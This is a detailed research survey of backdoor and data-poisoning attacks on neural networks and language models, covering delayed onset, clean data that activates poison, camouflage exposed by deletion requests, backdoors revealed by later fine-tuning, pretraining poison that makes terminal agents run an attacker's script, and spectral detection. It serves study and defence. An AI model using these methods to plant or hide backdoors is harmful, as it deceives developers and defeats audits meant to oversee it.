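An attacker inside the training system can choose the moment of onset. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors without changing any training example, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack. The attacker controls the software that assembles batches and selects clean images whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of a poisoned batch. The researchers trained an image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, then gave it ten such batches. With a trigger that spread across the whole image, the attack success rate averaged 91% when the attacker could compute the model's loss directly and up to 68% when they could not. Results varied widely between target classes, and a less conspicuous trigger never averaged more than 34%.

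Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, considered an attacker who can alter the code that calculates the loss but never sees the data or the finished model. One version of their attack stays inactive until training loss falls below a set level, mainly to save computing time. On ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), the attack began only after the second cut in the learning rate, at epoch 60 of 90. The finished model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99% of images with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 65.3%, the same as without the attack.

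Both attacks need access to the training system. They change a model once its loss is fairly low, but the harmful influence is also introduced late, so neither attack shows that data can remain dormant.

### A late change in the data mixture

Midtraining can create a similar delay without any attacker, especially since the learning rate is often falling by then. Suppose a run covers 10 million documents, and a faulty source supplies 1 in 100,000 of them for the first 90% of the run and 1 in 1,000 after that. The model sees 90 faulty documents in the first phase and 1,000 in the second. If it needs 200 to learn the fault, slow delivery again delays onset, this time until about 91% of the way through the run. If the low learning rate triples the number needed, onset comes at about 95%.

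The effect of late data on a model depends on the remaining learning rate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs that compare two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. One schedule holds the rate constant and then lowers it near the end. The other, called cosine, lowers it along a smooth curve throughout. The extra data produced the best benchmark score of the four runs with the first schedule but slightly lowered the score with cosine, possibly because too little learning rate remained for the model to adapt to the new mixture. The experiment tested data meant to improve the model, but the effect of a flaw in that data would depend on the learning rate in the same way.

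Data from earlier in training can influence a model more than the last data it sees. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests finished models on data from each part of their own training run. When the learning rate fell in steps, the loss could be lowest on data from well before the end. High-quality data also helped most when the developers inserted it at that point.

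The update rule for the weights suggests why. Weight decay erases past updates slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update loses about 26% of its size over the next 10,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth, by contrast, immediately makes each new update about 90% smaller. Poisoned data seen before the cut could therefore have a larger effect than the same amount seen afterwards.

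The fall in the learning rate might also reveal something the model had already learned. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that the loss drops much faster once the learning rate begins to fall after a long constant period. The usual explanation compares the loss surface to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights move downstream but also bounce between the valley walls, so the loss doesn't reflect all of their progress. At a lower rate, they settle towards the river and the loss drops to reflect that progress. With such a schedule, a flat loss in the middle of a run does not mean that training is nearly finished.

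A backdoor could conceivably behave the same way. The model would make hidden progress on the trigger for most of the run and show the behaviour only once the learning rate fell. If it had already trained on enough poison by then, this would be late onset, not slow delivery. The measurements so far cover only ordinary loss. A direct test would keep the proportion of poison constant, lower the learning rate near the end, and compare the attack success rate with an otherwise identical run that kept the learning rate high.

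## Poisoned data that works only once clean data is added

Thousands of poisoned examples can fail to teach a model the planted behaviour on their own but succeed when mixed with clean ones. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Clean data usually weakens a poison or, as in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, makes little difference. If it can also activate a poison, a developer who adds clean data partway through a run might bring out a behaviour that no earlier checkpoint showed. Clarke and colleagues did not test adding clean data partway through, but their experiments suggest when it could have this effect.

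### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment is the one with number lists and the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, the "teacher", to answer in German and used it to write the poisoned lists. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. A "student" model trained on such lists can still pick up the teacher's habits if both started as the same model, which is called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors as well as simple preferences, but is sensitive to the precise set-up.

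The 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no visible effect. With 100,000 clean lists added, the student responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that gave another name or no name. The same model wrote the clean lists, without the German instruction and for users who were not called Michael.

The extra training steps do not explain the rise, because training on the poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, still had no effect. Even with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never rose above 4.0%. Clarke and colleagues did not repeat the control for the smaller mixtures.

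They also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that share and peaked at 35% poisoned, so the size and position of the peak are uncertain.

### Birds, reward hacking and digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual way to plant a behaviour, so Clarke and colleagues also looked for the effect without it. In one experiment, they used 600 poisoned examples in which Michael asks for a bird and gets a name from an 1838 book that is no longer in use. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's questions on other subjects like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%. An AI judge scored the answers, probably too generously.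 A person checked 220 answers from a different model in the same experiment, all of which the judge had counted as 19th-century, and found that only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

Another experiment used reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing it well. Each poisoned example came with a system prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such "inoculation prompts" in training so that the model links the bad behaviour to the prompt and behaves well when the prompt is absent. After training on 970 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. After training on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples, it did so 15.7% of the time. In one such answer, the model advised waiting when a small child might have swallowed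 a button battery.

The mixture more than doubled the rate, though it contained only a fifth as much poison. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%. Every run had the same number of steps, so extra training cannot explain the increase. Clarke and colleagues reported each run at the epoch with the worst behavior, which inflates the rates slightly, but students trained only on clean examples reached just 5.4% on the same measure.

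The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The network was tested on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the same patch, though the training data never included those digits with it. The network classified 9.8% of these test images as 7s when trained without clean 0s to 4s, and 60.5% when trained with 9,000 of them. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead gave 6.2%. The number of training steps was again fixed, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 8 times in the largest mixture, compared with 38 times without the added digits.

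However, the poison in this experiment was harmful on its own. Without the clean digits, the network also read 83.5% of ordinary 0s to 4s as 7s, even with no patch, which any accuracy test would have caught. Adding the clean data removed this fault and left one that depended on the patch.

### Why clean examples help

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the student cannot learn from them which one goes with the German-speaking teacher. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or any trace of German. The task alone therefore cannot be what signals that teacher, so it must be the name.

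Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. The trait in a response is the sum of a contribution from the task and a contribution from the trigger, and the penalty is

a × (task contribution)² + c × (trigger contribution)²

The poisoned examples determine only the sum of the two contributions, and the penalty determines how that sum is divided. The penalty is smallest when the trigger's share is a/(a + c). Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a much weaker signal than the whole format of a number task. Under that assumption, the trigger's share is small and nearly all of the student's trait depends on the task. Ordinary chat doesn't include the task, so the trait hardly appears there.

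With clean data included, the expected result is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

*L* is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows in chat when the trigger is present. *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. *q* is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples that contain only the task and *c* examples that contain only the trigger, none of which show the trait.

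Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean data (q = 1), it gives:

| Clean examples (n_c) | c/n_p | c/(a + q·n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

L cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77, however much clean data the developer adds. With only 500 poisoned examples, the limit would be 0.25. This fits the finding that the student needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned ones and began to answer Michael in German at about 500.

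The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the student never answered in German. In the reward-hacking experiment, though, a common instruction dataset raised the misalignment rate from 6.7% to 9.7%, so the clean data does not always have to be closely matched.

Measurements inside two of the German-list students support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model's internal state in the direction associated with answering in German. An instruction to answer in German moved the original model by 736 units. Training only on poisoned lists moved a student by 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for other names, although it still answered in English. Training on the mixture moved a student by 600 units for Michael and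 almost none for other names. The poison alone had therefore caused a small shift toward German that was only weakly tied to the trigger.

### Where the formula fails

According to the formula, no amount of poison should work without clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, contradicts this. It began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered every prompt that mentioned Michael in German. The formula also puts the most effective mixture at

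poisoned share = √q / (1 + √q)

This is 50% for perfectly matched clean data. The peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q between about 0.2 and 0.3, which seems low for clean prompts that differ from the poisoned ones mainly in the name.

The formula also leaves out batches. With 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean data eventually weakened the attack. Two runs with 25,000 clean lists reached 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 reached 0% and 2%. Clarke and colleagues noticed that the minimum amount of poison was close to one poisoned example per batch, but this was not a strict requirement. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the attack still worked among 400,000 clean ones, even though batches contained only about half a poisoned list on average.

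Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where poison is usually much rarer, and these limits make it hard to predict what would happen there. But the backdoor does not require repeated exposure, since a student that saw 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists once each answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time. The optimiser also mattered. Gemma never learned the backdoor when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, a version of Adam, with plain gradient descent.

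### If the clean data arrives later

None of these experiments shows a delay within a training run, because the poisoned and clean data were mixed from the start. The appendices contain no test that trains on one and then the other. They include training curves for nine runs that updated all of Gemma's weights. In every run, the model began to answer Michael in German within the first few epochs, and in six the behaviour disappeared again between epochs 7 and 16. The curves are plotted by epoch, so they do not show how onset related to training loss, but they give no sign of a long dormant period.

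The regression model suggests that adding clean data later would shift the student from attributing the trait to the task to attributing it to the trigger. Suppose a developer first trains on poison alone, so that the student attributes about 97% of the trait to the task. The developer then adds clean examples while continuing to train on the poison. The clean examples push the task's contribution towards zero, so the student can fit the poisoned examples only by attributing the trait to the trigger. With the constants above and 100,000 clean examples, L would rise from 0.03 to 0.76.

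If the clean data replaced the poison instead of being added to it, it would still push the task's contribution towards zero. But clean examples contain no trigger, so they could not raise the trigger's contribution above its original 3%. This suggests that late clean data produces a backdoor only if training on the poison continues. That is an inference from a simplified model, and testing it directly would require running the experiment both ways, with clean data added to the poison and with clean data replacing it.

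The closest published test used poisoned data that already worked without clean data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on ordinary questions, and fell to 0.41% when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code. The clean data weakened the behaviour, and most of what remained appeared only with the code-format prompts.

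Mixing the two kinds of data from the start left much more misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions asked in the code format but to fewer than 0.4% of those asked without it. This is weak support for the idea that the poisoned data has to stay in the mixture, because ordinary chat is a poor match for insecure code and the insecure code did not need clean data to cause misalignment.

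### Poison exposed by a deletion request

Removing data can also activate a poison. Under privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, people can ask a company to delete their data, and the company may have to remove the data's influence from any model trained on it. Methods for doing this are called machine unlearning. The simplest is to retrain from scratch without the deleted data.

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could use a request to delete training data to make an image classifier misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker contributes two sets of slightly altered, correctly labelled images, the poison and the camouflage. During training, the camouflage pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the poison. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with a linear loss, the two pushes can cancel exactly. The model trained on both sets classifies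 the chosen picture correctly. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage, and the model retrained without it misclassifies the picture.

In the main tests, the attacker had to know the design of the victim's model and be able to compute gradients on a trained copy. On CIFAR-10, with poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of the clean data, the camouflage hid a working poison at least 70% of the time for four network designs and about 30% of the time for two others. The attack was less reliable on larger photographs. For a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, the poison worked in two of five trials, and the camouflage hid it in one of those two. The attack also altered about 13% of the training set, and changes that large could shift validation accuracy by up to 7 points.

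Later attacks use the same idea to hide a backdoor. *ReVeil* (2025) assumes an attacker with no access to the provider's model, and *UBA-ORL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning from recorded data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, report a particularly large change on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate rose from 8.91% to 89.01% after the developer removed 250 camouflage images and retrained the affected part of the model, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.39% to 90.82%. Two faster unlearning methods lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points, but deleting the same number of clean images lowered it by a similar amount, so the drop would not have been evidence of an attack.

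The missing camouflage may not fully explain the jump. With one of the faster methods, deleting 250 images, only about a sixth of the camouflage, raised the success rate from 12.67% to 87.87%. Yet when Zhao and colleagues trained a model with only a sixth of the usual camouflage from the start, the rate before any deletion was 35.08%. This faster unlearning method deliberately worsens the model's fit to the deleted images, which could strengthen the backdoor directly. The similar jump after partial retraining is harder to explain.

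When retraining from scratch exposes a backdoor, the original and retrained models come from separate runs on different data, so this is not a case of late onset. The retrained model may show the behaviour from its first epochs. To someone monitoring the deployed service, however, a safe model would seem to have suddenly changed.

### When two datasets pass separate audits

Developers often check each dataset as it arrives and combine them later. Homeopathic learning makes this risky, because a test model trained on the poisoned set alone may show almost no effect, and the clean set contains no poison to find. Training a test model on the final mixture would include the interaction between the two sets, but the tester would still have to try the right trigger. Camouflaged poison, by contrast, works alone, so testing it without the camouflage could reveal it, but testing the complete dataset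 would not.

Two datasets can interact this way even if nobody planted the poison. If one supplier's outdated medical answers share a header, as in the earlier example, adding another supplier's sound answers without it creates a contrast that could turn the header into a trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe a similar risk when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger, and tests that skip that subject would miss the trait.

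Selective inoculation prompting creates the same structure on purpose. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* recommends adding the inoculation prompt to examples that show the unwanted behaviour but not to safe ones. In its tests, this reduced how often the behaviour appeared without the prompt. But Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking result suggests that the contrast between the two kinds of examples could make the behaviour stronger when the prompt, or something like it, is present.

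Reading a dataset does not reliably reveal what training on it will do. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a model misbehave in a particular way. They scored the predictions by how often a harmful case ranked above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, and the best method reached 0.801. Each forecast covers one dataset, so a developer who checks data sources separately would miss any interaction between them.

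Judging examples one at a time has similar limits. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing the 20% of training examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, left the resulting model about as misaligned as before. Training only on the examples with the least estimated influence on misalignment still produced a misaligned model.

Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising templates and removing tags that identify the source before combining datasets. In their German experiments, removing the names from all the examples reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried. Real datasets may differ in ways that are harder to find, such as writing style or subject matter, and they have not tested whether standardising templates would be enough.

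## Backdoors that appear after a later stage of training

A model can pass inspection at the end of one training stage and misbehave after the next, even if the next stage uses only clean data. Researchers have produced this result in two ways. Some edit a model's weights so that fine-tuning by its next owner makes a backdoor appear. Others only add documents to the pretraining data, and find that the planted behaviour becomes common once later training turns the model into an agent. Only the second method tests what poisoned data can do alone.

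### Leaving the backdoor for the next owner to complete

An attacker who publishes a pretrained network chooses its weights but does not control the data the next owner fine-tunes it on. Clean fine-tuning usually overwrites the link between the trigger and the planted answer, so some attackers have looked for backdoors that fine-tuning would strengthen.

An early example is Latent Backdoor, which Yao and colleagues published in 2019. The trigger gives an image nearly the same representation as images of a chosen class, but the published network cannot yet output that class. The backdoor becomes complete when a user fine-tunes the network on data that includes the class. Shin and Park point out that the trigger already changes the network's representations before then, so its internal behavior is not normal. The attack also depends on the user leaving most layers unchanged. According to *Poison-then-Hide*,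 its success rate falls from 99% to 0% when fine-tuning updates every layer.

Hibernated Backdoor, by Ning and colleagues (2022), relies on the direction of the gradients. Suppose the attacker's loss is low when the model gives the planted answer to inputs with the trigger. One small step of fine-tuning on clean data changes that loss by about

change in attacker's loss ≈ −η × (clean gradient · attacker's gradient)

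where η is the learning rate and the dot measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If they are aligned, every step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor. The attacker chooses starting weights where this alignment is strong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, object that such an attacker needs the user's private data or a close substitute, since the clean gradient depends on it.

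### Hiding a finished backdoor

Shin and Park's 2024 attack trains a backdoor into a network, then suppresses it by retraining some of the layers to answer correctly when the trigger is present. The other layers still carry the backdoor, and later fine-tuning disrupts this suppression and reactivates it. Shin and Park got the idea from language models, whose safety training can weaken after fine-tuning on harmless data.

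In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 97.09% after the backdoor training, 0.07% after suppression and 94.07% after clean fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to 95% throughout. Even if a defender had known the trigger and tried it on the suppressed model, it would almost never have worked. But with a less visible trigger, the rate in a VGG16 network recovered only to 48.54%, and in some tests that updated more layers it stayed below 10%.

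Li and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't need the user's data. The attacker simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on public images, then adjusts the weights and a faint trigger pattern so that the trigger works after those steps while the published model still behaves like a clean one. They built the backdoor using ImageNet and fine-tuned the model on five other image collections, including flowers, food and pet breeds. The attack succeeded on 0.11% to 0.61% of images with the trigger before fine-tuning, and on 99.16% to 99.67% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's, and the attack evaded all seven defences they tried. Fine-tuning weakened the BadNets attack, which they ran for comparison, and on one collection its success rate fell from 91.16% to 4.49%.

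It is unclear how general the attack is. The planted answer was the first class in each collection, so an attacker would presumably need to know at least one class that the user's model will have. It is also unclear why the backdoor stays dormant before fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues removed the term that keeps the published model close to a clean one, the trigger worked 99.21% of the time before any fine-tuning. But their formula for the term compares the two models only on images without the trigger, so it does not directly require the trigger to fail.

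*Poison-then-Hide* tests a harder case in which the user updates the whole network for a different task. The attacker must anticipate that task and collect a small set of similar images. They then optimise a trigger against several simulated fine-tuned models, train the network on the task and the backdoor together, and suppress the backdoor before release. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to classify aerial photographs, the attack's success rate was 99.51% after poisoning, 0.01% after suppression and 87.05% after clean fine-tuning. Under the same conditions, Hibernated Backdoor reached 12.30% and Latent Backdoor 2.26%. FAB, a 2025 attack built for language models, was obvious before fine-tuning, with a success rate of 97.25% that then fell to 22.40%.

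The attack still succeeded 94.11% of the time when the user fine-tuned on a different collection of aerial photographs. It failed when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Success fell from 45.22% to 0.04% on a stricter measure that counts only images whose predicted class switches to the planted one. Li and colleagues' claim that their attacker needs no knowledge of the later task is therefore more surprising. *Poison-then-Hide* does not include their attack in its comparisons, so it is unclear whether that attack would pass the same test.

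In all of these attacks, someone chose the weights, often by optimising for a trigger that works only after further training. The results show that ordinary clean training can complete or release a hidden behaviour. They do not show that poisoned data alone can hide one, because a typical poisoned dataset contains nothing that teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Camouflage images, like those in the deletion attacks described earlier, can teach this, but the backdoor stays hidden only until someone removes the images.

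### Poisoned web text in a terminal agent

Hu and colleagues tested the data-only case from start to finish. Their attacker can add documents to the pretraining corpus but knows nothing about the model or the later training. The attacker wants the agent to download and run the attacker's script whenever it encounters the trigger. One trigger was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally in a request from someone who works at Anthropic.

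They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. Each model then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. For this poison with the file-path trigger, the table shows the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the malicious command, averaged over three training runs.

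| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The prompts used file paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general rule. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the later training alone could not have created the behaviour.

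The figures do not support the stronger claim that the behaviour appears only after agent training. After pretraining, the three largest models scored 1.3%, about 4% (inferred from the average of 30.2%) and 85.0%. Anyone who knew the trigger could already have found the backdoor in the highest-scoring model, while the other two looked almost clean. Fine-tuning could also weaken the backdoor. Every 0.6-billion-parameter model scored at least 3.0% after pretraining, but one scored only 0.2% after fine-tuning.

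Allowing 32 attempts makes weak backdoors look stronger. If attempts were independent, a model that produced the command 2% of the time would produce it at least once in 32 attempts on about 48% of prompts. The average single-attempt success rate for the largest models rose from 3.8% after pretraining to 48.7% after fine-tuning, so the increase is large on either measure.

Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the model learning the chat format during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model also scored close to zero on ordinary terminal tasks in that format. But fine-tuning also taught the models to answer requests with commands, because half of the main fine-tuning set, about 68,000 examples, came from terminal and coding data. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning the format from that of learning to issue commands.

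The results also depended on the trigger and the number of poisoned documents. With the unusual characters as the trigger, the largest models went from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after fine-tuning, and ended at 10.5%. The main runs used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With only 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, no agent of any size produced the command.

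This shows that poisoned text can have little visible effect at the end of pretraining and a large one later, without the attacker editing the weights directly. The poison was already present and the pretraining loss had flattened, but the effect grew when training moved to a new kind of data, so this is not late onset within a single stage.

### Which backdoors survive later training

Other experiments give mixed results on whether pretraining backdoors last. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training almost intact, and the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. It survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, also survived and worked better in larger models.

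The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but they did not measure its success rate beforehand, because most of their attacks were hard to measure on pretrained models. The models may never have learned the behaviour properly, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may not have been capable enough. The trigger still had an effect, as it often made the models produce incoherent text.

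Souly and colleagues could measure their German-switching backdoor before trying to remove it, which gave them a clearer starting point. They imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the backdoor's success rate in Pythia-6.9B almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. The clean examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, which made it easier to remove. They say their work does not settle whether pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

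Preference training can also suppress a backdoor from the stage before it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of the fine-tuning examples that taught refusal, or 2% of them, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. In a run with less poison, clean preference training then removed the visible effect. At all three model sizes, a reward model, which scores the quality of answers, gave similar scores to answers with and without the trigger. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but it barely changed their agents' behaviour.

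The difference may arise because later training removes what it contradicts. Preference data about harmful answers contradicts a backdoor that produces harmful answers, but it contains nothing about file paths and terminal commands. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and their experiments also differ in the models used, the amount of poison and the stage at which they added it.

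### Behaviour that a test cannot yet show

A backdoor for harmful compliance has a measurement problem of its own. A pretrained model simply continues the text it is given, so it will usually continue a harmful request with a harmful answer, trigger or no trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can evaluate this backdoor during pretraining. The useful measure is the difference the trigger makes:

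visible effect = harmful answers with trigger − harmful answers without trigger

Suppose a pretrained model gives harmful answers 90% of the time with or without the trigger, so the trigger has no visible effect. Safety training then lowers the rate to 5% without the trigger, but only to 85% with it. The visible effect is now 80 percentage points, although the model's behaviour with the trigger has hardly changed. These figures are invented, but any backdoor that preserves an old behaviour instead of adding a new one would follow the same pattern.

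The same fact may make such a backdoor hard to plant during pretraining. If the model already assigns a high probability to a harmful answer, the trigger does little to improve its prediction of the next words, so training does little to link the two. Gibberish, a sudden switch to German and an unusual command, by contrast, are all hard to predict without the trigger. This may be another reason why Zhang and colleagues' harmful-compliance backdoor was the one that failed.

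Souly and colleagues' successful version of that backdoor fits this account. They planted it while fine-tuning a model that already refused harmful requests, and they matched each poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. The trigger was therefore the only cue for which response to give. They did not test this explanation by repeating the fine-tuning without the refusals.

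Backdoors that depend on chat data can sometimes be detected in a pretrained model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reproduced Zhang and colleagues' prompt-repeating backdoor in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, as one of ten experiments in the same training run. To check whether the experiments interfered with each other, they also measured the backdoor without any chat training.

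### Not there yet, or not visible yet

When a poisoned model passes a test, a researcher can first try other prompts on the same weights. A few worked examples in the prompt can show a pretrained model the chat format. If the backdoor is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the prompt could instead contain several refusals, to test whether the trigger overrides them. If the trigger has an effect with any of these prompts, and has none in a clean model, the poisoned model already had the backdoor when it passed the test.

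Measuring the probability of an output can reveal a backdoor that sampling might miss. Suppose the trigger raises the chance of a malicious command from one in a billion to one in 10,000. With 32 attempts per prompt, the command would appear on only about 0.3% of prompts, which a tester might dismiss as noise. Calculating the command's probability directly would show a 100,000-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for false beliefs, comparing the probabilities of two opposing answers instead of sampling from the model.

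Neither method can prove that a backdoor is absent, since a different prompt might still bring it out. A low success rate is more informative if the model can already do the ordinary version of the task. Shin and Park's suppressed ResNet18 classified 94.90% of ordinary images correctly, so poor classification ability cannot explain why the trigger failed. The result for the suppressed ResNet-50 in *Poison-then-Hide* is harder to interpret because, before the user's fine-tuning, the model classified only 2.09% of ordinary aerial photographs correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would give. Its success rate of 0.01% may be low partly because it could not yet do the task.

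A researcher can test whether earlier poison matters by fine-tuning a poisoned checkpoint and a clean one on the same clean data. This comparison does not show whether fine-tuning revealed a finished backdoor or completed an unfinished one. To find out, the researcher would need to save frequent checkpoints during fine-tuning and compare the attack success rate with the model's skill at ordinary tasks. If the two rose together, the model probably lacked only the ability to carry out the behaviour. If the skill levelled off long before the attack began to work, fine-tuning was probably still building the backdoor. Hu and colleagues report results only for the end of each stage, so the rise from 30.2% to 92.0% could have come at any point in five epochs of fine-tuning.

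## Whether spectral detection catches late effects

Testing a checkpoint with the trigger works only for someone who can guess the trigger. Spectral detection doesn't require that guess, because it searches for the poisoned training examples using the network's representations of them. But those representations depend on what the network has learned so far, so there may be nothing to detect until it learns the trigger. Most of the evidence comes from finished models, so it bears only indirectly on late onset.

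### How the method works

Tran, Li and Mądry introduced the method for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Suppose an attacker adds aeroplanes with one coloured pixel to a training set and labels them "bird". The bird class then contains two groups, real birds and altered aeroplanes. The pixel is a strong clue to the label, so training tends to amplify the network's response to it, which moves the two groups' representations apart. The method looks for this separation:

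1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the network's representation of each.
3. Subtract the average representation from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector, v, which is the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
5. Score each example by ((representation − average) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
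6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned examples.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Real representations contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a class has four clean examples and one poisoned one:

| Example | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
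|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The average is (1, 0). After it is subtracted, the squared horizontal coordinates add up to 22 and the squared vertical ones to 2, so the top direction is horizontal. The poisoned example has by far the highest score. A defender who expects one poisoned example would remove 1.5 examples, rounded up to two, and so would also lose the clean example that scored 4.

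Tran and colleagues tested spectral detection on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. It usually removed all or nearly all of them, and the retrained networks responded to the trigger hardly more often than a network trained on clean data. The same calculation did not find the poison in the raw pixels. The method depends on the network to make the trigger stand out, so the timing of the test could matter.

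### How far apart the groups must be

Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

squared distance between the group means ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here, "separate" means that, for some cut-off score, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples score below it. The means must be about 11σ (√120 × σ) apart with 5% poison, and about 24.5σ apart with 1% poison.

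This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues describe its constants as "somewhat arbitrary". In one experiment, they added 500 altered aeroplane images to 5,000 bird images. Their published statistics imply that the group means were about 4σ apart, with σ measured on the clean bird images, while the condition requires 8.1σ. The method still removed all but 7 of the 500 altered images.

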